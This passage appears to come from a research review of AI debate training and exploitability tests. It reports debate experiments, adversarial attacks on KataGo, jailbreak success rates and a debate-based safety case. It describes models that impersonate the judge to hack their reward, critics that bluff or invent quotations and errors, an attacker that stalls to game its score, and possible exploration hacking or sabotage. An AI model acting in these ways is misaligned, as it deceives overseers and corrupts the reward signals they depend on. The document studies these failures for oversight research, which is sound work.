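If the critic finds the flaw with probability $m$, the shortcut earns $0.9 - 0.7m$ on average. When $m$ is below 1/7, this beats the correct solution's 0.8, so training rewards the wrong answer. Once the model stops using the shortcut, the critic is no longer trained to find the flaw. If $m$ then drifts below 1/7, the shortcut comes back, as in the cycle that Irving and colleagues described.

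More critic training would fix a missed flaw, but it could also produce the bluffing critic in the third row. Against a correct solution, an honest critic wins 20% of the time and a bluffing one wins 90%. Bluffing, a form of judge hacking, is the critic's best response to this judge, so a critic that tracked its inner optimum perfectly would bluff.

In the fourth row, the judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but training still favours them. The answerer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, so its answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse.

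### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in a high-school mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two thirds of the problems on its own. The researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

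| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and true answers. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it learned to add comments that looked as if the judge or Bob had written them. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. With a critic, the model did not develop this behaviour and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

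The two-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks in the table. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, the no-critic figure pools three, and the figure for true answers comes from one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

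The fourfold cut in the learning rate and the split batches also complicate the comparison. Alice changed less per step than the model without a critic, which could by itself delay the discovery of tricks, but smaller updates would not easily explain the higher peak. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would show how much of the stability comes from Bob.

The theory recommends updating Bob several times for each answerer update, but here both roles update the shared weights at the same time. Bob's reward levelled off early, and matches between earlier and later checkpoints suggest that Bob stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training. Bob may have been close to its best response by then, or it may have been stuck.

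Two further experiments froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could evidently learn to recognize more errors than it could make the judge accept. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy, or that the judge rarely changes its vote. The second task also differed from debate because Bob had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

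The scoring may also have made Bob's job harder. The judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. Pointing out the flaw may not be enough, so Bob and the judge may have to solve the problem themselves, even though debate was meant to spare the judge that work.

### Critics that learn to bluff

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which another team also trained an answerer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The problems were easier, and the answering model could already solve most of them. The team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement.

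The answers improved during training, and with the weaker judge they improved more than without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic often began by agreeing with the solution and attacked it in the last turn, when the answerer could no longer reply. These results match the fourth row of the table above. They come from a single random seed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

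Bob showed the same tendency in the DeepMind experiments. Before the researchers set a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in those early runs. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, but because he was rewarded for rejections, he eventually attacked in the same style as when he was prompted to make the strongest case against Alice.

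When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob's bluffs became cruder. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy nearly to the level she had reached with the stronger judge. But she also adopted bold type, capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals.

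In another run, both players were prompted to mislead the weak judge. Alice learned to ignore this instruction and solved the problems properly, because that was the easier way to win. Bob kept making up arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing him, yet Alice's accuracy rose about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable. Developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob, the critic, can argue one side regardless of the truth. This defence is reasonable as long as correct answers still get more reward than wrong ones. It fails if Bob's dishonest arguments become so persuasive that correct and wrong answers get the same reward, which developers would find hard to notice on tasks without known answers.

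### What word limits fix and what they may break

Kenton and colleagues tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on Bob's critiques but did not limit the length of his hidden reasoning. The restriction worked because the judge tended to favour longer critiques, and a short critique gave Bob less room to exploit that bias.

In terms of the inner problem, a word limit shrinks the set of critiques that Bob can choose from. If $Y_w$ contains the critiques of at most $w$ words and $Y$ contains all of them, then

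$$\max_{y\in Y_w} f(x,y) \;\le\; \max_{y\in Y} f(x,y).$$

The critiques outside $Y_w$ include both long-winded bluffs and careful explanations of real errors. Suppose the flaw in the shortcut takes 200 words to explain properly. Bob finds the flaw every time, but a 100-word version convinces the judge only one time in ten. The shortcut then earns $0.9 - 0.07 = 0.83$, more than the correct solution's 0.8. More training would not help unless Bob found a shorter way to explain the flaw, even though the result looks like a lagging critic.

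The word limit seems to have done little harm on competition mathematics. Runs with the three limits behaved similarly and reached similar peaks. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. Many errors in short mathematical solutions can be stated in a sentence or two. An error that depends on how several parts of a large program interact may need a much longer explanation, so a limit that is safe for mathematics could hide the most serious flaws in other domains. Kenton and colleagues share this worry and want protocols that prevent hacking without restricting what the critic can explain.

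An outside check on the critic's claims would target bluffing more directly. *RLAC* did this with fact checks and program tests, but these require claims that can be verified.

### Choosing the best of many critiques

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied debate without training any weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost $500 per question. A weaker model then judged every debate, and its probability of answering "yes" was used as the solution's score.

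With all the scores in hand, the researchers could simulate players of different strengths. A best-of-$n$ player draws $n$ options from a pool of $N$ and keeps the one that scores best for its side. The chance that it selects the option ranked $k$, counting up from the worst, is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The nested calculation first scores each solution against a best-of-$m$ critic, then has a best-of-$n$ answerer choose among the solutions using those scores. The critic therefore responds to every solution separately and can't lag behind a changing answerer, but it can still miss good critiques. With a pool of 50 critiques, a best-of-10 critic uses the strongest one only 18% of the time. If the model writes a decisive critique in 1% of attempts, the pool contains one only 39% of the time.

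The 28 questions in the experiments were programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. When the answerer optimized against the judge alone on programming problems, its score rose and its accuracy fell. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three task types. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals again added little.

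Arcadia Alignment calls the result on critic optimization inconclusive. Stronger selection puts more weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates noisier, so the experiment could not detect a small benefit. The average also hides differences between problems. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critiques tended to give a specific input on which the program failed. It made things worse on one problem, where even the selected critiques gave no such input.

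One of the successful critiques is less reassuring because it contains an error of its own. The problem asks for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree, and the proposed formula is wrong. The weaker critique contained no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique claimed that the answer for a centre with two neighbours is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's probability fell to zero. The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and four more on average to reach the second.

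The critic found a real counterexample through faulty arithmetic. The same kind of mistake could just as convincingly make a correct program look wrong. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge rewards confidently stated numbers, and here the judge didn't catch the error.

### Frozen critics and trained critics

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn during training. They report that these runs did about as well as, or worse than, training with no critic, and conclude that training Bob alongside Alice is essential. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimized one. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

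| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Programming, grid puzzles, formal proofs |
| How the answerer improves | Many steps of reinforcement learning | Picks the best of up to 20 sampled answers |
| Judge | Reasons first, votes eight times | Gives a probability for a one-word verdict |
| Trained or optimized critic | Learns throughout, with hidden reasoning | Picks the best of ten critiques, with no hidden reasoning |
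| Evidence on frozen critics | One sentence about preliminary runs, without figures | 28 questions, with wide margins of error |

Optimization pressure is the most likely explanation. A frozen critic and judge form a fixed source of reward, and a model trained against it for long enough can learn its weaknesses. Picking the best of 20 answers can make any given answer at most 20 times as likely. If the model impersonated the judge in one answer out of 10,000, this selection would raise the rate to at most one in 500. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, and in the DeepMind runs without a critic it raised the rate to almost 100%. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a trained critic may become useful only once the answerer has started to exploit the prompted one.

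The *RLAC* experiments are consistent with this. The frozen critic exposed fewer real errors as training went on, while the trained critic remained more effective.

A second difference is what "unoptimized" means. Arcadia Alignment scores a solution against its ordinary critic by averaging the judge's verdicts over many critiques, which removes much of the noise from any single one. A follow-up to its post found that this averaging gave a large improvement, and that selecting the harshest critiques added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. In the DeepMind training method, each sampled solution gets one critique. If the frozen critics also gave one critique per solution, Alice's reward was much noisier than in the best-of-$n$ experiment.

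The judges probably matter less, since Arcadia Alignment's conclusions about critic optimization stayed the same when it let its judge reason before answering on the programming problems. The critic's lack of reasoning may matter more. Without reasoning first, the critic often listed several false flaws before a real one, and by then the judge was less likely to accept it. The best of ten such critiques may be poor evidence of what a critic could do if it worked out the error before writing.

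The tasks differ in a similar way. A failing input proves a program wrong, so a prompted critic that finds one does nearly as well as a best response could. In the mathematics experiments, the critic may have to derive the whole answer and then persuade a judge who has a different answer.

Neither result settles whether critics need training. The claim that joint training is essential has weak support, because it relies on one sentence about preliminary runs, and the frozen critics in those runs may have been badly suited to that judge. The best-of-$n$ result shows that a prompted critic is enough under light optimization pressure on these questions. A better test would freeze a copy of Bob partway through a successful debate run and continue to train Alice against it. If her accuracy then fell, but stayed level in a run where Bob kept learning, the difference would come from Bob's continued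 learning.

### A prover and an estimator that barely learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator under the rules of prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. Both started from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model but had separate weights. They updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth, in line with the advice to update the follower more often. Larger language models decided whether the final subclaims were true.

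Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much its outputs had changed, remained almost flat. Models with three and eight billion parameters gave similar results.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn, and they say the failures do not come from model size or their implementation of the protocol. Yet they list small models, shallow debates and little control over the quality of the subclaims as limitations, and say these probably contributed to the failures.

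The flat KL divergence is the strongest reason to doubt the structural explanation. Because the prover hardly changed, its behavior does not show where its incentives lead. It was updated every fifth iteration, so it received at most 20 updates over 100 iterations, each with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The paper's abstract says that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator or give no information, but a prover that stayed close to its starting point more likely had those faults from the beginning.

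The estimator's failure is even harder to blame on the game. It learned from labelled examples, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the label:

$$(\text{label} - \text{probability})^2.$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, and the prover that supplied the examples barely changed. In a debate that Guan and Hou print, the estimator gives probabilities close to one half at every level, although it has access to the passage. A small model that struggles to understand a long passage would give similar probabilities without any opponent.

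The labels were also unreliable. In the same debate, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the second had little to do with the first, so the truth of the last subclaim was almost no evidence about whether the original answer was correct. The prover's rewards were therefore only weakly related to whether it was right.

A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that good equilibria exist, but not that a small number of noisy updates will find them. With $\rho = 3$ and three levels, against a strong Bob, the payoffs of an Alice who is always right and one who is always wrong may differ by only 1/81, or about 0.012. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 1,600 debates still has a standard error of about 0.012. Small experiments could easily miss the signal even if the incentives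 are correct.

Guan and Hou sensibly propose that developers first make the final labels reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are good, and then train a prover against that frozen estimator. If both players could learn separately but failed when trained together, that would be evidence of a mismatch between the game and its training. The published runs stop before that point. The players in them did not learn, which is a different problem from a critic that falls behind a learning opponent or one that learns to fool its judge.

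## Measuring the gap and what an oversight claim can rest on

To claim that a model withstands the best possible critic, a developer has to estimate how much more that critic would gain than the one used in training. Exploitability and the duality gap are the usual measures, and they can give different results for the same model and critic.

### Exploitability and the duality gap

In the two-by-two game from the first section, answer A gives the answerer a loss of 0 if the critic checks the arithmetic and 4 if it checks the assumptions. For answer B, the losses are 3 and 1. Suppose training ends with an answerer that gives each answer half the time and a critic that checks the arithmetic 90% of the time. The average loss is then 0.4 for answer A and 2.8 for answer B, so the reported loss is 1.6.

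A critic that always checked the assumptions would gain 2.5 against this answerer, so the answerer's exploitability is $2.5 - 1.6 = 0.9$. The answerer could also cut its loss by 1.2 if it always gave answer A to this critic. The duality gap adds the two possible gains:

$$\max_{y'} f(x,y') - \min_{x'} f(x',y) = 2.5 - 0.4 = 2.1.$$

Papers define "exploitability" differently. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for this sum. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) measures it from the value of the game. That value is 2 here, so the same answerer would score 0.5.

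The duality gap is a poor measure for oversight. Suppose the answerer always gives B and the critic always checks the arithmetic. The critic is already at its best response, and B is the answerer's safest commitment, but the gap is still 3 because the answerer could reduce its loss to zero by switching to A if the critic kept checking the arithmetic. A gap of zero identifies a Nash equilibrium, but a developer who will deploy a fixed model needs only the first half of the formula, the worst-case loss $\varphi(x)$.

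Errors in the payoff also affect the measured gap. Nie and colleagues prove that if two payoff tables differ by at most $\delta$ in every entry, the duality gap of a given pair of strategies differs by at most $2\delta$. A judge whose scores were always within 0.05 of the correct ones would distort the gap by at most 0.1. A small average error gives no such guarantee, because training a critic against the judge pushes the critic toward the exchanges where the judge is most wrong.

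Computing an exact best response in a large game would mean going through the whole game tree. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead train an opponent with search and reinforcement learning. In small games their estimate converged to the true exploitability. *ApproxED* (2023) uses learned best responses during training, to minimize an approximation of the exploitability directly. Any opponent $\hat y$ that such a method finds satisfies

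$$f(x,\hat y) \le \max_{y} f(x,y),$$

so its payoff is only a lower bound on the worst case. One strong opponent can refute a claim of robustness, but a weak one can't confirm it.

### Steady curves

A critic's win rate can stay at 50% because the critic is close to its best response, because the answerer learns to hide a new flaw for every one the critic learns to find, or because both have stopped learning. Similarly, a program that plays against a copy of itself wins half its games at any level of skill.

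A flat or falling loss is no better, as the double-peaked game showed.

### Four tests

Each of these tests compares the opponent from training with another one.

1. **Train the inner player further.** Copy both players, freeze the outer one, and keep training the inner one on the original reward. Measure its payoff on new questions until it has used up a compute budget that the developer set beforehand. Any rise is a lower bound on the lag.
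2. **Train new opponents.** Keep the outer player frozen and start from the base model, from early and late checkpoints, and from a differently built model. Report the strongest result, because the average hides the one attack that matters.
3. **Vary the number of inner steps.** Repeat the training run with, say, 1, 5 and 25 inner steps per outer step, then apply the second test to each outer player. If longer inner loops give outer players with a lower worst-case loss, the short loop was too short.
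4. **Play checkpoints against each other.** Match each outer checkpoint with inner checkpoints from the whole run. Losses to older opponents reveal forgetting or cycling.

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-$n$ experiments resemble the third test but take less compute, because they vary the critic's strength without training. Such experiments can miss an effect even without sampling noise. A slightly stronger critic barely changes how the solutions rank, and if the answerer chooses between only two solutions, even perfect scoring can't help when both are wrong.

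### Checkpoints 5% apart

Kenton and colleagues ran a narrow version of the fourth test. They matched each checkpoint of Alice with Bob from the same point in training, from 5% of the run earlier and from 5% later, and plotted Alice's win rate. Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed Bob for about the first 40% of training, and later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice for about the first 25%. After that the patterns became inconsistent, and they saw no clear cycling.

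The game $xy$ shows what a 5% spacing can detect. Suppose the players move round a circle of radius 1, and compare the outer player with an inner player from further along the circle by an angle $s$. Averaged over a lap, the later inner player gains

$$\tfrac12 \sin s,$$

while an inner player from the same moment gains nothing. If a lap takes 40% of the run, a checkpoint 5% later is 45 degrees ahead and gains 0.35. The later outer player has the same advantage over the earlier inner one. Both therefore seem to be improving steadily, although neither is getting anywhere. At a distance of 30% the sign reverses and the later inner player loses 0.5 on average, which would expose the cycle.

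So the heatmap is fair evidence against cycles of medium length late in training, since those would have looked like continued progress. It could miss a cycle that takes 5% or 10% of the run, because the average advantage is then zero. It could also miss a very slow cycle, since the advantage is only 0.08 if a cycle takes twice as long as the run. No checkpoint spacing can reveal an attack that Bob never used at any checkpoint, and all of these opponents came from the same training process.

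### Cheap attacks on a superhuman Go program

Go suits the second test because the rules decide who wins. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network to beat it. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

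The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then blocked the trick with a rule and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play well above the best human level, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. It was trained with about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

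The attacker was bad at Go and lost to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from the game records and beat a KataGo bot that started with nine extra stones. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. When South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

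Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Years of use without a known failure were therefore only weak evidence of robustness.

### Defences and new attackers

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tried a stronger one. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

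| Defender | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
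| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81% | 5% |

(The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues gave 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated KataGo's compute differently.)

The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, so a cross-play chart limited to those opponents would have made the defence look successful. But the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 search steps. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A human who knows how to stop one can stop the others, but KataGo's defences didn't carry over from one variation to another.

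The attackers from rounds five, six and eight got stuck and did poorly against the defenders they were supposed to beat. A developer who had stopped at one of those rounds might have declared success, but the ninth attacker beat those defenders too. Progress was also hard to predict, since the original ring attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked. A flat curve in the first test is therefore weak evidence that no better attack exists.

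The attacker's starting point affected which attacks training found. The attack without a ring came from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack. Against the final defender, however, two new attackers that skipped the intermediate rounds won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 search steps, far fewer than the ninth attacker. A developer who tested only new attackers like these would have missed the strongest known attack.

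An attacker can also exploit the test. While training one attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging out games to the move limit. It might have been winning on a score that would not have held if play had continued. They began counting such games as losses, and the stalling stopped after they increased the penalty.

The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more deeply. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defender took 282, which is why Tseng and colleagues see the search for attacks as the bottleneck. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, but it still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines both designs in a network that Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable.

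One definition of robustness is the least compute an attacker needs to win a given share of games. A successful attack puts an upper limit on that amount, but failed attacks can't establish a lower limit, no matter how many there are. Test reports should at least give the failed attackers' compute budget, starting points and methods.

Language models show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar attackers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, after which the attacker succeeded on 11.3% of harmful requests. Two outside methods that write readable prompts succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%, while GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens, succeeded on 25.3%. The defender was much safer than the original model, against which GCG had succeeded on 61.6%, but GCG's 25.3% was still the highest rate found and more than twice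 the trained attacker's.

### The premises of a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate both before and during deployment.

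The argument has four main claims. The table lists measurements that could support each one, including some from the tests above that aren't in the sketch.

| Claim | Measurements that could support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Shrinking gains from training, cross-play, further training against a frozen opponent, new opponents | Attacks that no search has found |
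| At such an equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | Trial debates with known answers, tests of the judge for biases | Questions without known answers |
| The error rate stays low during deployment | The same tests on new tasks, checks that retraining happens on time | Changes between updates |
| The remaining errors can't add up to unacceptable harm | Threat modelling, estimates of how many bad actions sabotage would need | Errors that occur together |

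Tracking error matters most for the first claim. The theorems behind the second claim apply only near a global equilibrium, so the argument fails if the critic is stuck at a local optimum, even with perfect debate rules. Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts. The first is that a good equilibrium exists that models of realistic size can play, which a proof can support. The second is that training has reached a local equilibrium, which can be supported by showing that returns have levelled off. The third is that this local equilibrium is approximately global, and they have little evidence for it.

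They think the main threat to it is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, though they call this mostly a hunch. The Go results suggest that ordinary search failure deserves at least as much attention, because some of those attackers probably got stuck even though they had no reason to hold back. Buhl and colleagues do list local optima as a possible failure, but say they have no good evidence against it.

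To rule out exploration hacking, the sketch requires an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get a robust one. One proposal is to use the first test above, which keeps training Bob against a fixed Alice, and to count it as evidence that Alice wasn't exploration hacking if her reward doesn't fall much. But the test more directly measures how far Bob was from his best response, and its result would be misleading if Bob were holding back. Other proposals include training a model to predict the returns to exploration and analysing the players' internals.

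The sketch also borrows an analogy from Irving and colleagues. A game of Go follows only one path through a huge tree of possible moves, but strong players choose that path well, so the result is evidence about which moves were best. A debate is supposed to work the same way. KataGo was a very strong player, but it misjudged a whole class of positions until it was almost too late to change the outcome. The analogy holds only if the players have no shared blind spots.

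*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Continued training during deployment answers part of this criticism, but the exploitability tests would also have to continue, because each update creates a new outer player.

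### Why debate is harder to test than Go

Without known answers, a rise in the critic's payoff is ambiguous. Suppose a developer freezes Alice, trains Bob further, and sees his win rate rise from 40% to 70%. Bob may have learned to find real flaws or to fool the judge. On questions with known answers, extra wins against wrong solutions indicate lag, and extra wins against correct ones indicate judge hacking. On other questions, the developer has to assume that the mix of the two is similar.

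Kenton and colleagues' frozen-Alice experiments don't fill this gap because they don't measure how many more debates Bob could have won under the ordinary debate reward.

More data won't correct for a biased judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in judgement to average out during training, but systematic errors remain. They also point out that in prover-estimator debate, a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim might never notice.

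If Alice's argument is obfuscated, as in the prime-number example, Bob can't find the flaw, so his training curve stays flat and all four tests could give a reassuring result. A developer can plant flaws, for example by multiplying two known primes and presenting the product as prime, and then count how many the critic finds. That measures detection only of flaws that people know how to construct.

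A critic that has stopped trying produces the same flat curve, and further training from the same weights may not change this. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling many responses from a trusted model for comparison. If the best of 100 critiques from this weaker model is better than the critic's own, the critic has missed an available reward. Otherwise, the critic may still be withholding attacks that the weaker model could never have found.

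### Errors that are costly once

Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage before the next update. If $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions between updates, and $T$ the total number of decisions, their bound on the total loss is of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains at the debate equilibrium. Quadrupling the number of decisions doubles the first term, because retraining corrects the mistakes that debate exposes. The second term quadruples, because debate keeps rewarding the errors it can't detect. A critic with a lasting blind spot adds to $\varepsilon'$, so even in a low-stakes setting retraining doesn't remove the harm from attacks it never finds.

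Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a given session is below one in a million. But if the agent behaves perfectly in 99% of sessions and badly throughout the other 1%, the average error rate is still 1% and the chance of sabotage is one in a hundred. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to prevent coordination across sessions, but this doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a session, so the average error rate isn't enough to support the fourth claim.

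When a single bad action can cause a disaster, an error rate of 1% makes at least one error almost certain over 1,000 independent actions. Keeping the chance of disaster below 1% over those actions would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. To show that with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 test cases without an error, compared with 300 for an error rate of 1%. The cases would also need known answers and would have to resemble the situations the agent will face, including any in which it would choose to behave differently than in testing.

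Buhl and colleagues say that their argument fails in such high-stakes settings, where retraining comes too late. One extension they suggest is to debate many candidate actions before the agent takes any. Their low-stakes design already includes a similar check, in which a finished paper must pass several debates. If each debate independently misses a false claim 10% of the time, all three debates in a set of three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if all three use a critic that can't find the flaw, the paper passes every time.
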